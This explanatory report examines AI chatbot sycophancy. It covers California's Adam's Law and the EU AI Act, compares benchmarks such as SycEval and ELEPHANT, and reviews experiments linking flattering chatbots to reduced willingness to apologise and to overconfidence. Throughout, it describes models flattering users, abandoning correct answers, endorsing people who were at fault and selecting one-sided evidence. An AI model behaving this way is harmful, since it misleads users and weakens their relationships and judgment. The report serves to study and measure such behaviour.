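The governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its main provisions are known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties, including the rule on flattery, begin on 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review.

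Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children may use, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures against those it identifies. The risks include severe psychological harm that a company could reasonably foresee in "a reasonable child". The company must also publish a child safety policy. So developers still make the first judgment about what might distort a child's preferences, but they now have to put that judgment in writing, and the state can penalise them for neglecting it.

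A company must have its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and another every two years. It also needs an audit before any major change that would increase the danger to children, according to its own risk assessment. Companies with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many specialised companion apps.

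The auditor reports whether the company has policies that comply with the law and whether it follows them, and describes how the company tested its precautions. The audit checks the company's procedures more than its effect on children. GovBuddy's text contains two versions of the audit section, and the one that leaves auditors' independence to AB 1405 should apply because the governor also signed that bill.

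Outsiders will see less under the final law than under the June version, which would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised, aggregated audit data. CalChamber had objected to sharing audit material with researchers. Under the final law, a company sends the Attorney General a summary and puts a shorter one on its website. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause, but it remains confidential. This is a missed opportunity to address the access problem described in the previous section.

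Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could bring a penalty of up to $50 million. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order a company to change its behaviour.

A child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on her behalf. They can sue over a company's failure to prevent flattery or to apply the default settings for children. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The family can recover actual damages and legal fees. The June version also mentioned punitive damages, which punish the company beyond the harm it caused, but the final text does not.

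This brings back much of what the new wording avoided. Nora's parents could use her chat log to show disproportionate praise, but to win damages they would also have to prove that the company's failure caused her serious distress. If she has become very fond of the chatbot, she may tell the court that it never upset her.

### A lonely adult

Daniel would get very little protection from California law if he lived there. An earlier law, SB 243 of 2025, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human when a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. These duties protect adults too, but neither restricts flattery or long hours of use.

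The June version of SB 1119 probably would not have helped him, because it seems to have covered only children. Legislators described both it and AB 2023 as measures for children, and Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, asked them to extend SB 1119 to everyone, which suggests that the group also read it that way. However, the bill's definitions referred to "users", and CalChamber complained that the same wording in AB 2023 could be read to include adults.

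Adam's Law would protect Daniel only as a side effect of protecting children. A company must either determine its users' ages or give all of them the protections it owes to children. If Daniel's company protected everyone, it would have to take reasonable measures against flattering him and limit his use to two hours a day until it knew he wasn't a child. He still couldn't sue under Adam's Law, because only children and their parents can.

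| Rule | Does it cover Daniel? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly | Proving that flattery impaired an informed decision and led to significant harm |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Probably not | Loneliness alone is not a listed vulnerability |
| California's SB 243 | Yes, but not for flattery or hours | It covers disclosure and suicide protocols |
| SB 1119, June version | Probably not | The bill was meant for children |
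| Adam's Law | Only if the company treats all users as children | He has no right to sue under it |

One can reasonably argue for leaving Daniel out, because he is an adult who may prefer a flattering chatbot to a chess club, and the state has no obvious authority to decide that he is wrong. But the same argument would leave out someone whose preference fails every test discussed earlier, including his own judgment after a break. Legislators could have helped adults make an informed choice without restricting them, for example by giving them a right to see how often the chatbot had disagreed with them.

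### A child of 14

Now suppose the same chatbot has flattered Nora into three hours of daily use, and she has stopped seeing her friends. In Europe, Article 5(1)(b) becomes much more useful, because her age is a listed vulnerability. A regulator would no longer have to show that the chatbot impaired an informed decision, but would still have to show that it exploited her age, distorted her behaviour, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

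In California, the strongest claim under Adam's Law would be about time limits rather than flattery. From July 2027, a chatbot's default settings must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them. If Nora's account shows three hours a day and no parent raised the limit, a prosecutor can establish the breach from the company's records, without anyone having to decide whether her wish to keep talking is healthy.

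The company might have a defence if it had good reason to think she was an adult. California's age-checking system relies mainly on a signal that parents set on a child's phone or computer, so she could appear to be an adult if her parents never set it. She could also reach three hours by using chatbots from two companies, because the limit applies to each company separately.

| Rule | Does it cover Nora? | Main obstacle |
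|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Possibly | The same as for Daniel, though her age may make harm easier to show |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Probably | Proving exploitation and significant harm |
| SB 1119, June version | Possibly | Proving the link to engagement and the impairment of her autonomy |
| Adam's Law, flattery | Yes | Proving that the company's precautions were inadequate |
| Adam's Law, time limits | Yes | Her age signal, or a parent who changed the setting |

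The limits are crude, because the law counts two hours of practising French the same as two hours of compliments. Parents can adjust them, which gives some of the judgment back to people who know the child.

A company could also obey the limits and still harm Nora. Its chatbot could talk to her in two 55-minute sessions a day, praise her drawings only as much as they deserve, and agree each time that her friends aren't worth the trouble. Unless the company had identified that danger in its own risk assessment, or a court counted the chatbot's agreement as encouraging emotional reliance, her parents would struggle to find a rule it had broken.

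## Whether sycophancy can be measured consistently

A prosecutor who claims that a chatbot's praise was excessive, or an auditor who claims that one assistant flatters people more than another, needs a test that gives much the same result when somebody else runs it. Researchers have built several tests, which all compare an assistant's replies with a baseline, such as a correct answer or what people would have written. The tests differ mainly in the baseline they use, and that choice can reverse the result. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one well-known test and the least sycophantic on another.

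### Giving up a correct answer

The most common kind of test challenges a model on an answer that someone can check. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro mathematics problems and medical questions, and had another language model grade the answers against a reference. It then challenged each answer and graded the reply.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which re-ran the test, explains how a language model writes the challenges. The model argues for a plausible wrong answer if the assistant's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong, with made-up support in both cases. The challenges come in four strengths, from a plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. Testers use each strength twice, once after the assistant's answer and once before the question in a new conversation, so every usable question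 yields eight trials.

Fanous and colleagues counted any change of answer as sycophancy, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They found it in 58% of trials, but the answer changed from right to wrong in only about 15%. Counting the other changes has some logic, because a model that reaches the right answer by trusting an invented citation is right only by luck. But *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test, objects that the overall rate also counts proper corrections as faults.

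Counting only harmful changes can make a less accurate model look safer, because it has fewer correct answers to lose. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and give way to 60% of challenges, whether their first answers were right or wrong. A model that was right at first on 80 questions makes 48 harmful changes and 12 helpful ones, while one that was right on only 30 makes 18 harmful changes and 42 helpful ones. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting harmful changes as a share of correct first answers.

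This method also checks only the answer. *FIGS* points out that a model passes if it sticks to a correct answer while praising the user absurdly. The method can't be used on Ruth's main question, whether she should quit, because no reference source gives the answer.

### Agreeing more than people do

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used human answers as the baseline for measuring social sycophancy, which protects the user's self-image and needn't involve any checkable claim. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For all 2,000 posts, other readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

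GPT-4o then marked whether each reply validated the user's feelings or perspective, whether it avoided clear guidance, and whether it accepted the user's framing without question. For each behaviour, the score is:

S = (1/N) × Σ (s_model − s_human)

N is the number of prompts, and s is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the model shows the behaviour as often as people do. On the requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. Models avoided clear guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60% for people.

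The gaps are large, but human answers are a debatable standard. Strangers on the internet have no obligation to the writer and can be blunt. A good counsellor would probably validate people far more often than 22% of the time, and few would call her a sycophant. Cheng and colleagues call their baseline pragmatic and let readers choose another, which can change the score considerably. In a third set of prompts, 3,777 statements containing doubtful assumptions, models failed to challenge the assumption 86% of the time. Cheng and colleagues had no human answers to these prompts, so they assumed a baseline rate of 50%, which gives a score of 0.36. If an assistant should challenge every such assumption, the same replies score 0.86.

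Their best test depends much less on human manners. They took 1,591 posts whose writers had been judged by other readers to be in the right, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. A model that could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault" told both people they were not at fault in 48% of the pairs. Some retellings may have softened the facts, and in some real quarrels nobody is to blame, but it is hard to explain so high a rate this way. A tester could do the same for Ruth by describing the month at the building firm from her manager's side.

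### Reversing advice to suit a preference

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, used a model's earlier advice as the baseline. They drew up 600 everyday topics in areas such as diet, money and work. For each topic, they asked each model 30 times whether it was good or bad, and kept the topic if at least 80% of the model's answers agreed. Then they started a new conversation, stated a preference that contradicted the model's usual answer, in words such as "I would like to try", and asked 30 more times. They offered no argument for their preference, so they counted every reply that switched sides as sycophantic.

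Across 17 models and 290,460 replies, the rate ranged from 5.3% for Gemini-3-Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. None of the eight closed commercial models exceeded 17.5%.

Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with the preference. The 80% rule allows up to a fifth of a model's neutral answers to differ from the majority, and such an answer would count as sycophancy if it came in the second conversation. Jiang and colleagues repeated the neutral question later and dropped topics on which the majority answer had changed, but they didn't subtract the remaining noise from their rates.

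In an invented example, a tester asks an assistant 200 questions on which it has a firm view, stating the opposite preference each time, and 70 replies (35%) follow her stated preference. When she repeats the questions neutrally, without a preference, 10 of 200 replies (5%) reverse anyway. Subtracting this 5% leaves about 30 percentage points due to the stated preference. With samples of this size, the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way if the replies are independent.

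#### When a reversal is good advice

Good advice often should change with what a person wants, so 30 points isn't necessarily a measure of sycophancy. If Ruth asks about evening classes and adds that she would love to take one, a sensible adviser becomes more favourable. For many everyday decisions, what the person wants is one of the most relevant facts. Jiang and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that a bare preference adds no relevant information, so a reversal "can only reflect sycophancy".

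Jiang and colleagues found that models reversed most often on education (39%) and on relationships and work (32%), and least on the environment (7%) and health (13%). They suggest that models give way when a topic sounds personal and the user seems entitled to a preference, and on some of these topics the user is entitled to one.

The test is partly defensible because the models were asked whether something was good or bad in general, and a careful adviser would be more likely to say "not for most people, but it might suit you" than to switch sides completely. However, every reply had to open with a verdict of good or bad, and the instructions stopped the model from addressing the user's preference at the start. A model that sensibly adapted its advice could therefore give the same opening line as one that flattered the user.

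To tell them apart, testers would have to label each question before seeing any replies. They would record whether the question is open (the right answer depends partly on what the user wants), whether any factual claim attached to the preference is true, and how much the user could lose by acting on bad advice. Li and colleagues propose a similar label for severity, which covers damage to the user's understanding and practical consequences.

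| What the user adds | Is the question open? | Factual claim | Stakes | Likely reading of a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd love to take an evening class" | Yes | None | Low | Proper adaptation |
| "I'd like to quit, and I have a year's savings" | Partly | True and relevant | High | Proper, if the reply relies on the savings |
| "I'd like to quit, and accountants always find work in a fortnight" | Partly | False | High | Sycophancy |
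| "I'd prefer to stop my blood pressure tablets" | No | None | High | Sycophancy |

These notes could change the meaning of the invented result. Suppose that 120 of the 200 questions are open and low-stakes, and that the preference shouldn't change the answer to the other 80. If 58 of the 70 reversals fall in the first group, only 12 of the other 80 replies are reversals, which is 15%, or 10 points after subtracting the 5 points of noise. If 42 of the reversals fall among those 80 instead, the overall rate is still 35%, but the noise-adjusted figure for the 80 rises to nearly 48 points.

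The annotation is a judgment about which preferences deserve deference, and the expert survey described earlier gives little reason to trust one person to make it. Still, publishing the labels lets others dispute that judgment, which a tester makes even without labels when she chooses the questions.

### Moving further than the evidence

A user's opinion can also be evidence, in which case an assistant should take some notice of it. Bayes' rule gives the right amount:

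new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the user's statement would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose an assistant puts Ruth's chance of finding a similar job within a month at 0.30, and she says she is sure she will. Perhaps 60% of people who find work that quickly felt sure beforehand, compared with 40% of those who don't, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the old odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, by 1.5 gives new odds of about 0.64, or a probability of 0.39. An assistant that moves to 0.70 has overshot by 0.31. Justifying 0.70 would take a statement with a ratio of about 5.4, such as, perhaps, one that mentions a second interview.

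In practice nobody knows the ratio for a remark like hers. To avoid needing it, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for probabilities in three situations, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action in a story was moral. One version of the prompt gave no opinion, another said a named stranger believed the outcome would occur, and a third said the user believed it. The same opinion should carry the same information whoever holds it, so if a model moves further towards the user's opinion than the stranger's, the extra movement is sycophancy.

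All the models in Atwell and colleagues' main comparison shifted their estimates more when an opinion came from the user than when it came from a stranger. Converted from log odds, the extra shift would raise an estimate of 50% to about 52% in GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, 65% in Llama 3.2 3B and 76% in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-4o-mini's total shift was 0.40 in log odds, but only 0.08 of that came from replacing the stranger with the user, so a test without the stranger as a control would have overstated its sycophancy about fivefold.

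The control is fair for these tasks because the user has no inside knowledge of them. It would be less fair for Ruth, whose view deserves more weight because she knows more about her career than a stranger does.

Atwell and colleagues also applied Bayes' rule directly, but to a separate piece of evidence rather than the user's opinion. They asked each model how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, calculated what the model should conclude from its own numbers, and measured the error in its actual conclusion. A sycophantic shift usually increased the error if the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually reduced it if the model had underreacted. A tester who looked only at errors might therefore mistake sycophancy for better reasoning in a model that underreacts to evidence.

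This standard requires consistency but not truth, so a model could hold absurd views about the evidence and still pass if it reasoned from them correctly. The standard also can't be applied without a number to check, and Ruth's assistant gave none when it told her that she deserved better.

### Asking people

Another approach is to ask readers whether a reply seems sycophantic. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people, in three samples, each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot. The researchers narrowed 30 statements about the chatbot to eight, in three groups. These are uncritical agreement (including supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions), obsequiousness (including excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

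Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels of validation, labelled critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. About 1,000 people rated the replies on six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective". The ratings rose with the level, especially steeply between affirmative and sycophantic. People can evidently tell support from flattery when the replies are written to differ.

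Real replies are harder to rate because a reader can only rate what she notices. An assistant that never mentions Ruth's savings may seem thoughtful and restrained. Both scales also raise the sycophancy score for agreement even when the user is right, so a reply that correctly agrees that a manager is a bully would look somewhat sycophantic. One statement in Yu and Rau's scale is that the assistant would have agreed even if the user were clearly wrong. A reader of one reply can only guess whether that is true, but Cheng and colleagues' two-sided test measures it.

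Warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues found that readers consistently saw more empathy in chatbots that scored higher for sycophancy. They also found that excitement was associated with favourable impressions and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones. The three scores are more useful separately, because a total score could rise when an assistant only became more cheerful.

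### Why Gemini came both first and last

Ye and colleagues point out that *SycEval* ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while *ELEPHANT* ranks it as the least. They attribute the conflict to the different behaviours the two benchmarks measure. A model may abandon an algebra answer when a user objects, yet still tell a user bluntly that they treated their sister badly. Ye and colleagues also cite research which found that agreement and praise are separable inside a model, so researchers could increase or decrease one without changing the other.

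That is probably the main reason, but there are two others. First, the tests used different models, Gemini-1.5-Pro in *SycEval* and Gemini-1.5-Flash in *ELEPHANT*. Second, the ranking in *SycEval* depends on counting changes from wrong to right answers as sycophancy. Gemini-1.5-Pro changed its answer in 62.5% of trials, the highest rate of the three models, but it went from right to wrong in only 9.3%, the lowest. If *SycEval* had counted only changes from right to wrong, it would also have ranked Gemini as the least sycophantic, although Gemini may have had fewer correct answers to change.

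Newer tests continue the pattern.

| Test | Gemini model | Behaviour measured | Gemini's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SycEval* | 1.5 Pro | Any change of answer after a challenge | Most sycophantic of 3 |
| *ELEPHANT* | 1.5 Flash | Social sycophancy in personal advice | Least sycophantic of 11 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 3 Flash | Reversal of advice after a stated preference | Least sycophantic of 17 |
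| Yu and Rau | 3.1 Pro | Perceived over-validation in conflicts | Among the top 3 of 10 |

This evidence doesn't show whether Gemini is sycophantic, and that question is too vague to be worth asking. The more specific question of how often this version gives up a correct medical answer has a reasonably stable answer. Customers learn very little from a low sycophancy score if the company advertising it doesn't name the behaviour measured.

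### Longer conversations

Most of these tests end after one or two replies, but Ruth's conversations lasted a month. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which covers 1.2 million trials on medical questions, shows that even a second turn changes what a test measures. If the user's false claim is in the first message, a trial counts as sycophantic when the model gives a wrong answer that matches the claim. If the claim comes later, testers keep only the trials in which the model first answered correctly, and count how often it reverses itself. The first rate can include errors the model made because it didn't know the answer, which the second excludes. The two rates therefore aren't comparable, although both are called medical sycophancy.

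Even a low rate of giving way also adds up over repeated challenges. If an assistant gave way to 5% of challenges, and each challenge were independent, it would give way at least once in 20 challenges about 64% of the time. Real challenges are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, and a test with only one challenge can't show which. In the earlier experiment with Lee, a long history made one model's replies riskier and another's safer, so the direction may differ between models.

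Ye and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which a model gradually softens a correct assessment and no single reply contains a reversal. Bayes' rule shows how a single-turn test could miss this. Ruth's confidence justified moving the assistant's estimate from 0.30 to 0.39. If she repeats herself on three more evenings and the assistant makes the same adjustment each time, its estimate rises to 0.49, then 0.59, then 0.68. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but she has given it no new evidence since the first evening, so the estimate should have stayed at 0.39.

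A tester can catch this by comparing the model's last reply with its answer in a fresh conversation containing the same facts. The tester needs a list of what the user disclosed, which is tedious to compile for a month of chat but practical for a scripted conversation.

### Mistakes by AI graders

People can't realistically read 290,000 replies, so researchers usually have a language model grade them. How well they check the grader varies. Fanous and colleagues checked theirs on only 20 items from each dataset. Even if a grader got all 20 right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. Cheng and colleagues had three people label 450 replies, and GPT-4o matched the majority label at least 83% of the time on each behaviour.

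An error rate of 17% can still distort a comparison. Suppose two assistants are sycophantic in 10% and 50% of their replies, and a grader mislabels 17% of both the sycophantic and the non-sycophantic replies. The grader will report rates of about 24% and 50%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 26. The ranking stays the same, but it might not if the grader were more lenient towards one company's style. Cheng and colleagues got similar scores when they repeated their grading with other models, which is some reassurance.

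Graders do much worse when they can't see the user's message. When Jiang and colleagues showed two small language models only the reply and asked whether it was sycophantic, the models were right 55% and 52% of the time on average, while guessing would have scored 50%. Classifiers trained for the task did better, though replies from GPT-5.6-Luna were still almost impossible for any of them to classify. Larger graders might do better, but part of the problem is that advice slanted to please the user can read exactly like impartial advice.

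Ratings on scales written for people also need checks. Yu and Rau had four language models rate the same replies as their participants. The models put the five levels in the right order but used the scale differently from people. Language models also supplied all the ratings behind Gemini 3.1 Pro's high position, so that result still needs confirmation from human readers. Yu and Rau recommend human checks or several graders.

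### Correcting too far

A model could get a perfect score on *SycEval* by never changing an answer, and on the preference test by ignoring what anyone wants. Developers who train models to improve these scores may therefore produce an assistant that disagrees needlessly, and a test that counts only agreement will score this as an improvement.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of reducing sycophancy in small open models. One was to train the model on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion. This appeared to work in Gemma-2-2B, where it cut the share of sycophantic answers to a set of questions about language research from 91% to 49%.

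They also ran Syco-Bench, a set of four tests. On three of them, a score below zero means the model is biased against the user. After the training, the model was less fair to users in ordinary disagreements and more agreeable when they were deluded. Its score for siding with the user over a friend fell from −0.28 to −1.82, its score for favouring the user's ideas over someone else's fell from 0.53 to −0.74, and its score for mirroring the user's position fell from 4.39 to −0.36. Its score for accepting delusional statements rose from 2.90 to 3.52.

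Gemma-2-2B is tiny by current standards, and larger models may respond better, but the result is a good reason to test for too much resistance as well as too much agreement. Testers should include cases in which the user is right or offers a valid correction, and count how often the assistant resists. The scores that Cheng and colleagues use can fall below zero if a model validates people less than other people do, and developers should treat a large negative score as a fault too.

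### What a test report should contain

The gap between API and chat results described earlier also appears in social sycophancy, so any report of sycophancy results should state which access route was used. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapts *ELEPHANT* to compare the two routes, using 1,000 of the forum posts and 1,000 two-sided pairs.

The other entries below follow from the problems already described. The right-hand column fills them in for the invented 200-question test, using more invented details.

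| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact model, access route, settings and date | Version 2.1, chat interface, memory off, 3 March |
| Behaviour tested | Reversing advice after the user states a preference |
| Baseline and its own rate | Neutral question repeated: 10 of 200 reversed |
| Result with margin of error | 70 of 200 reversed; 30 points above baseline, give or take 7 |
| Labels for openness, claims and stakes | 80 questions on which the preference should not matter: 12 reversed |
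| Length of conversation | One message; no evidence about longer use |
| Grader and human check | One language model; agreed with two people on 138 of 150 replies |
| Needless disagreement | Rejected 9 of 100 valid corrections |
| Exclusions | 14 questions dropped because the model had no firm view |

The tester should also publish the questions, the labels and the replies, at least when the users are invented. Someone who thinks a counsellor is a better baseline than a stranger on Reddit could then rescore the same replies without rerunning the test. This matters most when the developer did the testing, because an outsider could apply a different standard without the company's permission.

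## Whether users' approval tracks their benefit

A sycophancy score measures how often an assistant agrees with people, but not whether the agreement harms them. Companies that train on ratings, or use them to choose between versions, assume that people mostly like what serves them. This assumption can hold even if a user sometimes gives bad advice a thumbs-up, as long as the versions that users like best are generally the ones that leave them better off. Critics think the assumption fails because agreement raises ratings without helping users.

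Testing whether users' approval tracks their benefit requires measuring both how much people like an assistant and how much that same assistant helps them. Approval is easy to measure. To measure benefit, researchers have used willingness to apologise, satisfaction with friends, success at a puzzle and the quality of an email, and the answer depends a good deal on which of these count as benefits.

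### Advice about a quarrel

The best-known experiments come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the one behind *ELEPHANT*. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, they first tested 11 models and found that the models often agreed with users. Even when Reddit readers had blamed the person asking, the models endorsed their actions 51% of the time. The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

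In two of the three experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit quarrels, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit readers that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight exchanges. The table shows how much the agreeable replies changed people's answers, compared with the disapproving ones. Most of the scales ran from 1 to 7.

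| What people rated | Reading, experiment 1 | Reading, experiment 2 | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who talked to the agreeable model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, yet they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

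People often described the agreeable model as objective or fair. Stanford's account of the research (2026) suggests that models rarely tell users outright that they are right and instead use neutral, academic language. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

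These results show that people can prefer a reply that makes them less willing to apologise. It is less clear whether that reply harmed them, because the experiments had no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues say they left it out because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), they told one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The one-point gap could therefore mean that agreement made people self-righteous, that blanket disapproval made innocent people doubt themselves, or both.

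An apology is also good for someone only if she has something to apologise for. If Ruth's manager really had bullied her, an assistant that made her less willing to apologise to him would have helped her. The reading experiments are stronger on this point because independent readers had blamed the poster, but the participants were only imagining themselves in the poster's place.

The survey of models also has the baseline problem described earlier. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), their reply to Shaoshuai Meng's letter in *Science*. They leave open whether a user's friends would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

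### Three weeks against a neutral assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added the missing comparison, a neutral assistant that took no side. The model revised this assistant's replies to remove any leftover praise. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to this assistant, an agreeable one, a challenging one or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do some damage.

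People liked the agreeable assistant more than the neutral one. They found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over three weeks even though the assistant kept no memory between conversations.

But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it needs confirmation because the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. The researchers suggest that the agreeable assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the agreeable group. A separate experiment with 592 people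 found something similar after one conversation. Those who had talked to the agreeable assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

This could be what happened with Ruth's brother. He didn't change during the month, but his questions about her savings may have seemed more tiresome after an evening with an assistant that never asked any.

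The agreeable and neutral groups did not differ significantly on several other measures: time spent with others, feeling understood by them, willingness to admit that they might be wrong, and general wellbeing. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This makes it more likely that the disapproving replies produced part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues reported, although the two teams asked different questions.

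The agreeable assistant also did some good. In an experiment with 391 people, it gave them more emotional support than the neutral one, by about half a standard deviation, and a stronger sense that someone recognised their strengths, by nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation. People said these were the kinds of support they most wanted from those close to them. Feeling better after a bad day is a benefit even if it fades by morning, so a developer could fairly say that the users got the comfort they were rating. But the higher ratings were not evidence of a more lasting benefit.

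### Warm words and one-sided facts

An agreeable reply usually combines kind language with a selection of facts that favour the user. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the two. Their three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Talking to an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and people preferred such chatbots. The third experiment found that the one-sided facts made views more extreme and certain, while the validating language made the chatbot more enjoyable. The paper was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

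If this result holds up, developers may not have to choose between approval and benefit. An assistant could tell Ruth that her frustration makes sense, then give her the reasons for staying as well as those for leaving. That might keep most of what she enjoys without making her so sure of herself. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that writing replies in a warm, informal style rather than a machine-like one made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise.

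However, a more extreme political view isn't necessarily a worse one, and nobody has a set of correct answers to political questions. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a puzzle with a known answer. They also explain why selective evidence would mislead even a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The rule works if the evidence is a fair sample of the world, but a sycophantic assistant picks evidence that fits the user's stated hypothesis. The user doesn't know this, so she counts each example as independent support.

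Suppose two people are undecided about whether accounting jobs are plentiful. Four in five accountants find work quickly when jobs are plentiful, and one in five when they are scarce. One person guesses that jobs are plentiful, and the assistant tells her three stories of quick success. The other guesses that they are scarce and hears about three long searches. Each story multiplies the odds on the person's guess by four, so after three stories the odds are 64 to 1. Both people have gone from 50% to more than 98% certain of opposite conclusions without learning anything about the job market. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that users' beliefs get no closer to the truth on average, while each person tends to become surer of her own guess.

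They tested the idea on 557 people, who saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants gave a guess and said how confident they were, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which doesn't.

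| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| As it normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot's normal behaviour was about as unhelpful as deliberate confirmation, and people shown random sequences found the rule five times as often. The evidence that contradicting people helps is weaker. The difference between contradicting and confirming could easily be chance (p = .143), and the difference between contradicting and normal behaviour was barely significant on a one-sided test. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to choose, and 11.8% found the rule. Praise therefore wasn't obviously worse than normal behaviour, which fits with the finding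 that people are misled mostly by one-sided facts.

Batista and Griffiths did not ask people how much they liked the chatbot, so their experiment covers benefit but not approval. Still, it suggests why people might rate useful evidence poorly. Random sequences lowered people's confidence by more than half of the scale on average, and about 70% of those who saw them still didn't find the rule. Many of them presumably finished the task knowing only that they had been wrong.

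### When more flattery earns nothing

More agreement doesn't always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one left unmodified. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified version, 45% for the mildly sycophantic one and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

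Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each use one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version lower than the unmodified one for respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified one. The unmodified version already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark where 50% would be neutral. A company with a fairly agreeable assistant may therefore gain little by making it more agreeable, although a study with about 50 people per version could miss a small gain.

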